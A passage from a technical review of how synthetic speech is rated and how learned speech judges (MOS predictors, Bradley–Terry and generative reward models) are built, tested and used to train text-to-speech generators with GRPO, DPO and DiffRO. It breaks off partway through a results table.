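Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, whatever the quality of the recordings, so a recording's score depends partly on the others in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with an earlier test of 187 voices, including some natural speech. They repeated it with new listeners and only the better half of the voices, then the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11, five of which were human recordings.

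In the original test, nobody gave any of the top 11 voices a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, many did, and the MOS of the lowest-ranked voice fell by 1.28 points, even though the recordings were the same. Listeners still used the higher ratings more often, which suggests they kept some sense of absolute quality. The narrower test also found 25 statistically significant differences between pairs of the top 11, compared with 2 in the original.

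Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that range effects may be why an older system, Tacotron 2, seems to have got worse. Its reported MOS was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. They acknowledge that those tests also differed in listeners, sentences and training data, so range effects may explain only part of the fall.

This bias shifts all listeners' ratings in a test in much the same way, so adding listeners won't remove it, and the split-half correlation can be high despite it. When developers pool ratings from several tests to train a judge, a 4 may mean something different in each test. Direct comparisons avoid much of this problem because listeners don't have to place recordings on a scale. *PrefSQA* (2026) argues that people also find relative quality easier to judge consistently, but warns that preference pairs derived from old MOS ratings inherit the noise in those ratings.

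Results for whole systems are usually much steadier than ratings of single recordings, because they average over many recordings as well as many people. During reinforcement learning, however, a judge has to score single recordings. An earlier paper by Cooper and Yamagishi, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), cites an online test that gave consistent results on five days with five sets of listeners, and a reanalysis in which the significant differences between systems stabilised once at least 30 people took part. In the test of the top 11 systems, scores correlated with the original ones at 0.42 for whole systems but only 0.20 for single recordings.

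### The same words, read and heard

Developers of spoken assistants often reuse people's preferences between written replies by converting the replies to audio. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether preferences stay the same when people hear the replies instead of reading them. They chose 100 conversations, each with two alternative replies, from PRISM, a public collection of chats with language models. In the main experiment, 48 people in the United States read the replies and 46 others heard them in a single synthetic voice. Everyone rated the quality of the content from 1 to 100, and each reply received about nine ratings as text and nine as audio.

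Listeners were about as consistent as readers. The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. For the average of nine people's ratings, it was 0.81 and 0.74. Neither difference between audio and text was statistically significant. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that reliability is moderate with three or four raters and good with about nine. Most pairs in *SpeechJudge* had two or three raters.

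When listeners preferred one reply, their ratings of the two replies differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 points for readers. A rule that treated any gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard more real preferences from listeners than from readers. Longer replies received higher ratings in both speech and text, but the effect was about 40 per cent stronger in text. Both groups also rated the second reply slightly higher, so experimenters need to vary the order.

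Readers and listeners favoured the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts, where chance would give 50. Broukhim and colleagues treat this as a sign that preferences about text may not carry over to speech. But people who received the replies in the same form hardly agreed more often. When the researchers split each group at random for 30 of the prompts, the two halves chose the same winner 56 per cent of the time for audio and 54 per cent for text. Two full panels should agree somewhat more often, because each half had only four or five people per reply, but the 53 per cent alone still does not show that hearing a reply changes people's preferences.

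A statistical model of the individual ratings provides better evidence. It showed no overall shift between text and audio, but it fitted the data significantly better when the shift could vary from prompt to prompt. The shift had a standard deviation across prompts of about 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the most extreme case, a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, and one reply gave three facts while the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, by 82 points to 48, but listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. Broukhim and colleagues picked this example because the disagreement was so large, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

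The panel had a reliability of 0.81 but could not reproduce its own choice of winner, probably because the reliability figure covers all 200 replies. People may agree that the replies to one prompt are better than those to another without agreeing which of two replies to the same prompt is better. For audio, a single person's ratings matched the full panel's favourite on only about 60 per cent of prompts. GRPO ranks rollouts of the same prompt, so it relies on this harder comparison. A judge's training data can therefore look reliable overall but contain little dependable information about the differences that GRPO needs.

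## How is a judge of speech built, and how accurate is it?

A judge has to score speech that no listener has rated. To build one, developers usually start with a neural network already trained on large amounts of speech and train it further on listeners' judgments. The four main designs are a regressor that predicts a mean opinion score (MOS), a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairwise comparisons, a generative judge that generates a written explanation, and a critic that compares a reading with a human recording of the same sentence.

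### Predicting a MOS

In a regressor, a pretrained network converts the recording into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns that list into a predicted rating. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual MOS. If listeners gave a recording 4.2 on average and the regressor predicts 3.7, the squared error is 0.25. UTMOS, the predictor that tends to mark down foreign accents, works this way.

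Regressors take little compute to run but often fail on unfamiliar material. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on pairs of recordings from six collections of rated speech. A regressor was correct if it gave the higher score to the recording with the higher MOS. UTMOS was correct on 86.7 per cent of pairs from BVCC, the test of 187 voices that Cooper and Yamagishi later partly repeated, but on only 61 to 73 per cent of pairs from the other five collections. NISQA, a regressor published with its own collection of telephone-quality speech, scored 85.1 per cent on that collection and between 51.5 and 73.5 per cent on the others.

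### Learning from pairs

A Bradley–Terry judge can use the same network, with one recording going in and one number, r, coming out. Only the training differs. Each example is a pair of recordings, A and B, and the listeners' choice between them. The model converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that listeners prefer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the judge gives A a score of 1.3 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that listeners prefer A is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or 69 per cent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the listeners' choice. If they chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If they chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores closer together, more than twice as hard.

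Elo ratings use the same model on a different scale, and a score difference of 0.8 corresponds to about 139 Elo points. As with Elo, only the differences between scores have meaning, and those differences are enough for GRPO.

Training on pairs also avoids the problem of differing scales between listening tests. Cao and colleagues built their data set, MOS-Pref (MOS-RMBench in an earlier version of the paper), by pairing recordings only within the same collection. They then trained two versions of Qwen2-Audio-7B on 55,333 of these pairs. The Bradley–Terry version was right on 80.0 per cent of the 9,240 test pairs, and the version that predicted MOS on 75.8 per cent. On a collection that neither had trained on, the scores were 77.7 and 72.2 per cent. The test somewhat favours the Bradley–Terry version, because that version was also trained to compare pairs.

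### Judges that write out their reasons

A generative judge is a language model that accepts audio, writes an analysis of the speech, and then gives its scores as part of the text. Training one is difficult mainly because listeners supply choices or ratings but almost never explain them, so developers have another model write the explanations.

Zhang and colleagues built SpeechJudge-GRM from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that takes in text and audio. For training data, they started with their 99,000 annotated pairs and removed ties. They also removed pairs whose word error rates differed by 12 percentage points or more, because annotators tended to choose the more intelligible reading regardless of its delivery. After they set aside test data, about 42,000 pairs remained.

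For each pair, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote an analysis of prosody, pacing, articulation and overall naturalness, and scored both readings from 1 to 10. On 25,000 pairs, its scores favoured the same reading as the annotators' majority, and the team trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to imitate its analyses of those pairs. The team then trained Qwen on the 17,000 pairs that Gemini got wrong, using a variant of GRPO. Qwen wrote eight analyses of each pair, and each analysis received a reward of +1 if its scores favoured the annotators' choice and −1 if they did not, regardless of its reasoning.

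In that second stage, the judge's answers are checked against the annotators' choices. These are noisy, because the training data include pairs on which annotators split two to one, and such pairs are probably overrepresented among those Gemini got wrong. The first stage was still necessary, because the original model could not make use of written reasoning. When the team merely asked it to analyse the readings before scoring them, its accuracy on the test pairs fell from 60.6 to 52.9 per cent.

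Shen and colleagues wanted the explanations in their judge, GSRM, to rest on measurements, so they converted the pitch, loudness and duration of every vowel in the training conversations into labels from "very low" to "very high". GPT-4o used only the transcript and these labels to write an evidence log for each utterance, covering its likely context, any filler words, strengths and possible faults. They then gave GPT-4o the whole log and the listeners' ratings, and had it explain how the evidence in the log led to the ratings. Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 4,579 conversations to produce the log, explanation and ratings from the audio alone.

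In one of the paper's examples, listeners rated a conversation about a rescued puppy 2 out of 5 for human-likeness. GSRM's log lists an extremely high pitch on the vowel of "think", a flat "all" in "I'm all ears", and long vowels in "bath" and "bed" that suggest uneven pacing. GSRM scored the conversation 4 for intonation, 3 for pacing and 2 overall.

The log lists places a developer could check, but it has weaknesses as an explanation. No software measures the vowels when the finished judge scores a recording, so "extremely high pitch" is the language model's prediction. GPT-4o also had the answer when it wrote the training explanations, which encourages explanations that sound plausible but may not be true. In the puppy example, the log doesn't explain why the overall rating is 2 and not 3.

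The log improves the scores. When Shen and colleagues trained a version without it, the correlation with listeners on conversations from an unfamiliar model fell by about 0.08. When they kept the log but left out pitch, the correlation fell by more than 0.12. Duration mattered less than pitch, and intensity mattered least.

Shen and colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to improve the judge with reinforcement learning. They trained it on 500 written examples, then used GRPO on the remaining 4,079 conversations, with a reward that fell as the predicted rating moved further from the listeners' rating. The judge began to give almost every recording the same score, and its correlation with listeners dropped from 0.249 to 0.012. A constant guess near the middle earns a fairly high reward when most ratings lie close together. A second reward, shaped like a bell curve around the correct rating,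 prevented this collapse, but the correlation reached only 0.270, compared with 0.465 for imitation on all 4,579 examples.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the base model had learned too little about judging speech for reinforcement learning to improve it. That fits the success of SpeechJudge-GRM, which was trained to imitate 25,000 analyses before reinforcement learning. The form of the reward may also matter, since a judge that gives both readings in a pair the same score gets no reward for picking the better one. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning after the full imitation training, so it doesn't show whether that would have helped GSRM.

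### Comparing a reading with a human one

The critic in Audio8-TTS measures how far a synthetic reading is from the human one, and it needs no written reasons. Cai and colleagues had to train it to identify which differences matter.

The team first had six open text-to-speech systems clone the same voices and read the same sentences. Listeners compared the results in pairs without knowing which system had produced them. The team used the votes to rank the six systems by quality and placed the human recording above all six. Four of the systems supplied training speech for the critic, and the team held back the other two for testing.

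They then made worse versions of each synthetic reading by using software to detect its pauses and shorten them in steps until none remained, leaving the words and pitch unchanged. This produces readings in a presumed order of quality without further listening. This order can be wrong, since a reading with too many long pauses would improve as they shrink.

To score a reading, the critic passes it and the human recording through a frozen speech network, adds curves for pitch, energy and voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating), and aligns the two in time. A small trainable network turns the remaining differences into a distance, d, and the score is

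s = −30 · tanh(d / 30)

A distance of 0 gives a score of 0, the maximum. A distance of 15 gives −13.9, and very large distances approach −30.

Three main loss terms shape the scores:

- The pause term requires the score to fall by at least a margin, m, each time the pauses shrink. If m were 1 and the score fell only from −8 to −8.4, the loss would be 0.6.
- The ranking term works like a Bradley–Terry model and keeps the systems in the order of the ladder. As the pauses shrink, it asks for smaller differences between systems.
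- The erasure term adds up the score differences between systems once all the pauses are gone, and training pushes that sum towards zero.

The erasure term deals with generator fingerprints, the traces that every system leaves in its audio. A critic could learn to recognise the best system by these traces and score it highly without assessing the delivery. Cai and colleagues treat any difference that remains after pauses are removed as a possible fingerprint. But differences in melody and stress also remain, and penalising them may teach the critic to rely too heavily on pauses. A fourth term penalises scores that duration or energy alone could predict.

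The team tested the critic on 89,600 synthetic readings from 5,600 combinations of sentence and voice that it had not trained on. The scores put the human recordings first and ranked the systems in the expected order, including the two held out of training. This is good evidence that the critic does more than recognise the four systems it trained on. However, the test ranked whole systems, while GRPO compares several readings by one system. The design also requires a human recording of every sentence used in training.

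### Accuracy on clear cases

Zhang and colleagues' test set, SpeechJudge-Eval, has 1,000 pairs of synthetic readings. A judge must pick the more natural reading in each pair, and guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. "Regular" and "expressive" describe the recording whose voice the generator copied.

| Judge | All (%) | Regular (%) | Expressive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
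| Lower word error rate | 57.9 | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 60.6 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1 | 73.5 | 66.2 |
| Bradley–Terry judge | 72.7 | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM, imitation only | 75.3 | 77.8 | 73.7 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 77.2 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM, ten votes | 79.4 | 80.5 | 78.7 |

In the last row, the judge writes ten analyses of each pair and the majority decides.

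These figures overstate every judge's accuracy, because the test keeps only pairs on which all annotators agreed, which are the easier half of the data. Even on these pairs, the best judge gets one in five wrong. Cao and colleagues kept the close pairs in their test, and their best judge was wrong at least 40 per cent of the time on the pairs with the smallest differences in MOS.

Zhang and colleagues examined SpeechJudge-GRM's mistakes by hand. The judge sometimes chose a clean but robotic reading over a lively one with slight background noise, though annotators consistently favoured the lively one. It also sometimes chose a flat reading with perfect articulation over a natural one with a small slip, and marked down emotional speech with very high pitch as unnatural. They did not count these errors, but several favour the flat delivery that recogniser-based rewards already encourage.

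The written analyses are less reliable than the choices. Speech researchers rated the analyses 1 if they were mostly invented, 2 if the general tendency was right but details were vague or partly wrong, and 3 if they were correct and specific. SpeechJudge-GRM's analyses averaged 2.17.

GSRM predicts ratings, so Shen and colleagues instead measured how well its predictions correlated with the listeners' average rating. On new conversations from the system that produced its training data, the correlation was 0.401, barely above the 0.384 of a regressor trained on the same ratings. On conversations from a different model, GSRM reached 0.465 and the regressor only 0.236. Oddly, GSRM did better on the unfamiliar speech. Noisier ratings in the first set can't be the reason, because listeners were equally consistent in both.

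### Accuracy on unfamiliar speech

SpeechJudge-GRM does much worse on speech unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 sentences, comparing recordings by two English-speaking voice actors with a commercial system's clones of them, and counted the human recording as the right answer. SpeechJudge-GRM scored 62.4 per cent, and the Bradley–Terry judge scored 50.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning had raised SpeechJudge-GRM's score from 40.8 per cent after the imitation stage, a larger gain than on the main test. Nobody asked listeners whether the human recordings sounded more natural than the clones. If some clones sounded just as natural, no judge of naturalness should score near 100 per cent.

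Another team's tests gave more worrying results. In *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment for Live Streaming Speech Synthesis*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built Live-ProsodyJudge for the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, whose synthetic hosts sell products in live broadcasts. They compared it with SpeechJudge-GRM and with Gemini-3.1-Pro, the model Live-ProsodyJudge was trained to imitate. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge matched the human label, with ties counted as errors. Three annotators labelled each pair in the first four test sets.

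| Pairs compared | SpeechJudge-GRM | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Live-ProsodyJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS before and after fine-tuning (417) | 55.9 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Two readings by the same generator (111) | 48.6 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| Two different generators (315) | 54.0 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| Human recording and Qwen3-TTS (200) | 42.0 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| IndexTTS2 and FireRedTTS (222) | 83.3 | 85.1 | 86.5 |

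The comparison disadvantages SpeechJudge-GRM because the annotators followed a rubric that rewards energy and salesmanship, which SpeechJudge-GRM was not trained to value. Live-ProsodyJudge was trained on Gemini's use of the same rubric. Gemini also had one attempt per pair, while the other two had ten. Still, SpeechJudge-GRM did no better than chance in the second row, which is the comparison that GRPO depends on. With only 111 pairs, all of them unanimous, each figure in that row is uncertain by about nine points either way.

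Guan and colleagues ran a second test of the same ability. A generator produced eight readings of each text, and Live-ProsodyJudge compared all 28 possible pairs and selected the reading with the most wins. Two annotators independently ranked their top three readings, and they chose the same three in the same order for only 136 of the 400 texts. On those 136, the judge's selection matched their first choice 72 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick.

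SpeechJudge-GRM also did poorly in *UniSRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), scoring 57.2 per cent on pairs of readings of the same text. The preferences in that test reflect speaker similarity and correct wording as well as naturalness, so some of the loss again comes from a change in criteria. A developer who uses someone else's judge would therefore do well to test it first on pairs from the generator it will judge, labelled by the standard that generator is supposed to meet.

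### Scalar or generative?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generative judges are more accurate than scalar judges, which output only a number. Cao and colleagues find the opposite. On MOS-Pref, their scalar (Bradley–Terry) judge scored 80.0 per cent and their best standard generative judge 77.6 per cent. Within each study, both kinds of judge started from the same base model and used the same pairs. Neither result seems to be due to chance in which pairs were tested. By a rough calculation, chance could produce a gap of up to about 4 points in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the gap is 4.5, and up to about 1 point in Cao and colleagues' study, where it is 2.4.

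The kind of speech may be part of the cause. In SpeechJudge-Eval, the generative judge leads by 6.5 points on expressive readings but only 1.5 on regular ones, a difference too small to mean much with 400 pairs. MOS-Pref contains a lot of noisy, distorted and telephone speech, and Cao and colleagues state that their study does not model prosody, emotion or speaking style. A written analysis may help in judging delivery but add little in judging how noisy a recording is. The results on SingMOS, a collection of singing, fit this explanation, with 77.5 per cent for the generative judge and 74.8 for the scalar one. But the scalar judge leads by 2.4 points on SOMOS, whose ordinary synthetic speech is closest to SpeechJudge's regular pairs. The scalar judge also leads by 4.6 points on the collection held out of training, which includes both singing and synthetic speech.

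The base models also differ: Cao and colleagues used Qwen2-Audio-7B, which is older than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. In their test, without further training, the older model picked the better recording 44.9 per cent of the time and the newer one 60.2 per cent. A weak base model probably reduces a generative judge's accuracy more than a scalar judge's, because a generative judge has to describe what is in the audio, while a scalar judge only needs useful numbers from inside the network.

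Two details of method may have tilted the results further. Cao and colleagues have the generative judge give whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and count ties as errors, while a scalar judge almost never produces a tie because its scores have many decimal places. They also retrained the whole network for their scalar judge, so it may have been stronger competition for the generative judge than the Bradley–Terry judge that Zhang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

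The base model and the kind of speech seem the most likely causes, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate their effects. Settling the question would require training both kinds of judge from the same base model on both data sets and reporting ties separately. Compute also matters in practice, because a scalar judge scores eight rollouts in eight short runs, while a generative judge that compares pairs must write up to 28 analyses.

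Cao and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing the generative judge's reward. The new reward gives more credit for a correct answer, and a smaller penalty for a wrong one, when the two recordings have nearly the same MOS. This raised overall accuracy from 77.6 to 78.1 per cent, and from 76.9 to 78.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy stayed near 55 per cent on pairs less than 0.2 MOS points apart, where the difference may be little more than noise.

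### The order of the clips

A scalar judge scores each recording separately, so the order of a pair cannot affect the result. A judge that receives both recordings together may give a different answer when their order changes. Guan and colleagues measured this by having SpeechJudge-GRM judge each of 417 pairs ten times, five times in each order. The second recording won 66.8 per cent of the judgments and scored almost one point higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. For Live-ProsodyJudge, the second recording won 50.7 per cent.

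Its training may explain the difference. Gemini judged every training pair four times, twice in each order, and the team kept only those with the same winner every time. They also made sure the winner came first in half of these pairs. They did not test these steps separately.

A judge can pick the first and second samples equally often and still change its answer on individual pairs when the order is swapped. *M5-TTS* uses a judge called VoiceJudge, trained on about 100,000 human preference pairs, to compare its own speech with a rival system's. M5-TTS won 84.9 per cent of 311 pairs in one order and 86.5 per cent in the other, a difference of only five pairs. But the winner changed in 23 pairs, 14 in favour of M5-TTS and 9 against, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total. They would not cancel so neatly in training, where each comparison can affect an update.

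Judging both orders and averaging the scores removes the bias caused by order, but takes twice as many judgments. Taking ten votes in the same order doesn't help, because each vote carries the same bias. Judges that compare pairs can also contradict themselves, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cao and colleagues checked 565 sets of three recordings for such circles and found them in 2.8 per cent of sets after imitation training, and in a single set after reinforcement learning.

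### Scoring each quality separately

Several recent judges score each quality separately, because a developer cannot tell from a single score whether a reading lost on its melody or its pacing. The judge in *UniSRM* compares two readings of the same text on wording, speaker similarity, expressiveness and naturalness before choosing the better one. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge of spoken dialogue that assesses the content of a reply separately from its timing.

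Rewarding a judge only for its final choice does not ensure that its scores for each quality are right. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their judge on the same-text pairs. The version trained by imitation alone was 60.2 per cent accurate on the overall preference and averaged 60.9 per cent on the four qualities. Adding GRPO with a reward for the overall preference barely changed accuracy on that preference, at 60.4 per cent, and lowered the average on the four qualities to 59.0 per cent. Accuracy on wording fell most, from 83.5 to 76.9 per cent.

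They then added a reward equal to the share of qualities on which the judge favours the right reading. A judge that gets three of the four right receives 0.75 from this reward, even if its overall choice is wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 65.1 per cent, and average accuracy on the four qualities rose to 62.7 per cent. Naturalness remained the weakest, at 44.0 per cent. The labels for individual qualities are less reliable than the overall preferences, because Gemini scored each quality while people checked which reading was better overall.

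UniSRM scores far higher on judging replies in a conversation, at 88.9 per cent, but much of that test is easier than it sounds. Wang and colleagues made many of the bad replies by changing the words, and choosing the reply with the lower word error rate scores 84.1 per cent.

Guan and colleagues found a more basic failure, which they call verdict coupling. Live-ProsodyJudge was supposed to compare readings separately on fluency, intonation, emotion and live-streaming expressiveness, but in all 140 test pairs it picked the same winner for all four qualities. In effect, the four scores repeated one overall preference, and they matched confident human labels for the separate qualities only 48.0 per cent of the time.

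To separate the scores, the team asked Gemini about each quality separately and removed the overall verdict from the training text. When Gemini's answers about a quality were inconsistent, they left out that quality but kept the rest of the pair. The retrained judge gave mixed verdicts on 90 of the 140 pairs, and its agreement with the human labels rose to 67.9 per cent.

They then applied GRPO with a separate advantage for each quality, applied only to the part of the analysis that discusses that quality. If an analysis is right about fluency and wrong about emotion, training reinforces the passage on fluency and discourages the passage on emotion. With a single shared reward, the two signals would partly cancel. Agreement on the 140 pairs rose further, to 71.4 per cent.

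On larger sets of unanimous labels, with ten analyses per pair, the judge reached 86.1 per cent, compared with 85.1 for GRPO with a shared reward and 84.1 without GRPO. The gains on each of the four qualities are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement so far seems to come from collecting separate labels, and these tests detect little added benefit from the more elaborate reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues have not yet used the separate scores to train a generator.

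## How does a judge's score change the generator?

A training algorithm uses the judge's score to make small changes to the generator's parameters, which determine how likely the generator is to choose each code.

### From four scores to an update

In Audio8-TTS, the apology takes 430 codes. The generator had a probability for each code when it chose it, so the probability of the whole reading is the product of 430 numbers, and its logarithm is a sum of 430 terms. Calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters to increase that sum. The basic update, as Lambert writes it, moves them in this direction by an amount proportional to the advantage, A:

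change in parameters ∝ A · ∇ log π(reading)

Here π is the generator's probability for the reading, and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase.

GRPO is one way to calculate A. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. For reading i with score r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge gives four readings of the apology the scores below. Their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation is 0.474.

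| Reading | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | −0.3 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.9 | −0.6 | −1.26 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.26 |

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each score with a prediction from a second network, the value model. That network is usually about as large as the generator and is hard to train because the judge scores only the complete output. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. However, it usually takes many more samples per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's textbook. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and *M5-TTS* uses eight per sentence.

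Large updates are risky, because the scores describe readings from the generator as it was before the update. GRPO therefore maximises the average, over the codes of each reading and then over the readings, of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · K

The ratio ρ is a code's current probability divided by its probability when the generator produced the reading. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a code had a probability of 0.10, there is no further incentive to raise its probability above 0.12 in reading 4 or lower it below 0.08 in reading 3. If an earlier update moved a code's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula prevents clipping from limiting the correction.

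Clipping has an effect only when the algorithm updates more than once on the same readings. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so ρ was always 1.

The second term is the KL penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy. For each code,

K = q − log q − 1, where q = (probability in the frozen copy) / (current probability)

K is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. A code whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 has a K of 0.016, and one that has risen from 0.10 to 0.40 has a K of 0.64. Clipping limits the change from a single batch of updates, but many small changes can add up, so the penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. The penalty's weight, β, is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in *M5-TTS*.

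Averaging over codes gives each code in an 860-code reading half the weight of a code in a 430-code reading, so a long bad reading gets a lighter penalty per code than a short one.

### What happens to the judge's mistakes

If the judge overrates this voice by half a point, all four scores and their mean rise by 0.5, so the advantages stay the same. They also stay the same if the judge compresses its scores into half the range. GRPO can therefore use a judge whose scores are too high or too close together, as long as the same shift or scaling applies to every reading in the group.

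A judge's error doesn't cancel if it differs between readings. If reading 1 is the flattest of the four and the judge overrates flat delivery by one point, reading 1 scores 4.2 and its advantage rises from −0.63 to 0.88, the highest in the group. The judge repeats this error in every group that contains a flat reading, so the effect accumulates over training.

Random errors point in different directions from group to group, so they mostly slow training down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works this out for a grader that marks answers right or wrong. The expected difference in advantage between good and bad answers is proportional to

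J = 1 − (share of bad answers marked right) − (share of good answers marked wrong)

A grader that misjudges 20 per cent of correct outputs and 20 per cent of incorrect ones has a J of 0.6. Any J above zero moves the generator in the right direction, and at zero the generator learns nothing. However, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that training with such errors still improves on the starting model but settles at a lower final accuracy. This is likely because a weaker signal cannot overcome as much of the pull back towards the starting model. Neither analysis covers a judge that consistently prefers the wrong thing.

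Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured how much random error in the reward can slow training. They trained language models to answer requests for film recommendations on Reddit, where several people usually reply with different titles. The standard method rewards a generated list for matching one person's reply, drawn at random. The choice of person accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the advantages. Rewarding any title that anyone had suggested let training reach the same validation score in 25 to 53 per cent of the steps the standard method needed, across films, books and music. This pooled reward also changes what counts as a good answer, but a version that only averaged out the random draw improved results too. Scoring speech by the taste of one randomly chosen listener would presumably slow training in a similar way.

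Dividing by the standard deviation makes random error worse when the readings are nearly equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the true quality plus noise. The variance of the scores is then approximately

variance of scores = V + τ²

where V is the variance of true quality within the group and τ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the scores in the table are the true qualities and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. V is 0.225 and τ² is 0.04, so noise makes up 15 per cent of the variance. Now shrink the true differences tenfold, to qualities of 3.47, 3.53, 3.44 and 3.56. V falls to 0.00225, and noise makes up 95 per cent. GRPO scales both groups to the same size, so the second changes the generator as much as the first while carrying almost no information.

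*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. Some developers discard groups whose scores are all identical, but a scalar judge almost never produces such ties.

One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In the example, the nearly equal group would then have advantages about 40 per cent as large as the other group's. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested this on a language model trained with a Bradley–Terry judge. Without the division, the model's win rate in creative writing rose from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent, and its answers were slightly more varied. Another language model graded the writing, so this is weaker evidence than human grading would be. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as expected from the noise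 explanation.

The risk applies to speech because rollouts of the same sentence often sound alike, and even Cao and colleagues' best judge did little better than chance on the closest pairs.

### Training on pairs

DPO uses the judge to label pairs instead of to produce a scalar reward. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, describe a typical set-up. They had CosyVoice 2 read each text five times, then chose a preferred reading, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻, by word error rate and speaker similarity. A learned judge can make the same choice by taking its highest- and lowest-scoring readings. The loss is

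L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and π_ref is the probability in the frozen copy. This is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train judges, except that the score of a reading is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the reading has become since training began.

Before training changes either log-probability, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred reading by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2. The bracket is now 5, and with β at 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.47. As the gap widens, each further step has less effect. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when both readings become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls faster.

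In offline DPO, developers generate all the pairs from the starting model and label them once. As the generator changes, it makes new kinds of mistakes that the old pairs do not contain. Online DPO generates new pairs from the current model during training. The three rounds in Shin and colleagues' call-centre study were a slow version of this with people as the judge, whereas an automatic judge can label new pairs at every step.

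In DPO, judge errors produce wrong preference labels. In the worked group, the judge would pair reading 4 with reading 3, which are 1.2 points apart. With the same random error of 0.2 per score, it would almost never reverse them. If the gap were 0.12, it would choose the wrong reading about 34 per cent of the time, and the loss would give that label as much weight as any other. Developers can reduce these errors by discarding close pairs, but this leaves less training data. That filter does not help when a judge consistently overrates flat speech, because such a judge may reverse pairs that are far apart.

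### Passing gradients through the judge

GRPO and DPO use what the judge puts out but not how it arrived there. Gao and colleagues' own method, differentiable reward optimization (DiffRO), also uses the judge's internal calculations to find out how the score would change if each code changed. The chain rule of calculus then links the score to the generator's parameters:

change in score per parameter = (change in score per code) × (change in code per parameter)

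To avoid rendering audio, the team built a judge that reads codes directly. They took SenseVoice, a speech recogniser, replaced its sound input with a code input, and trained it on more than 13,000 hours of speech. It recognises words, and it learned from other models' labels to estimate emotion, quality, age and gender. Codes carry less information than sound, so its word error rate in English was somewhat higher, at 11.3 per cent against SenseVoice's 8.67.

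Another obstacle is that the generator picks a single code at each position, and a gradient can't be calculated through such an abrupt choice. DiffRO solves this with the Gumbel–Softmax method, which adds random numbers to the codes' log-probabilities and picks the code with the highest total. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling. To calculate the gradient, the method replaces this choice with a smooth weighting over all the codes. The version in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) still gives the judge a single code at each position.

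Gao and colleagues compared DiffRO with DPO on a version of CosyVoice 2 they had fine-tuned on five Mandarin speakers. The DiffRO reward here was the log-probability the code-reading recogniser assigned to the correct text. The table shows error rates as percentages.

| Training | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
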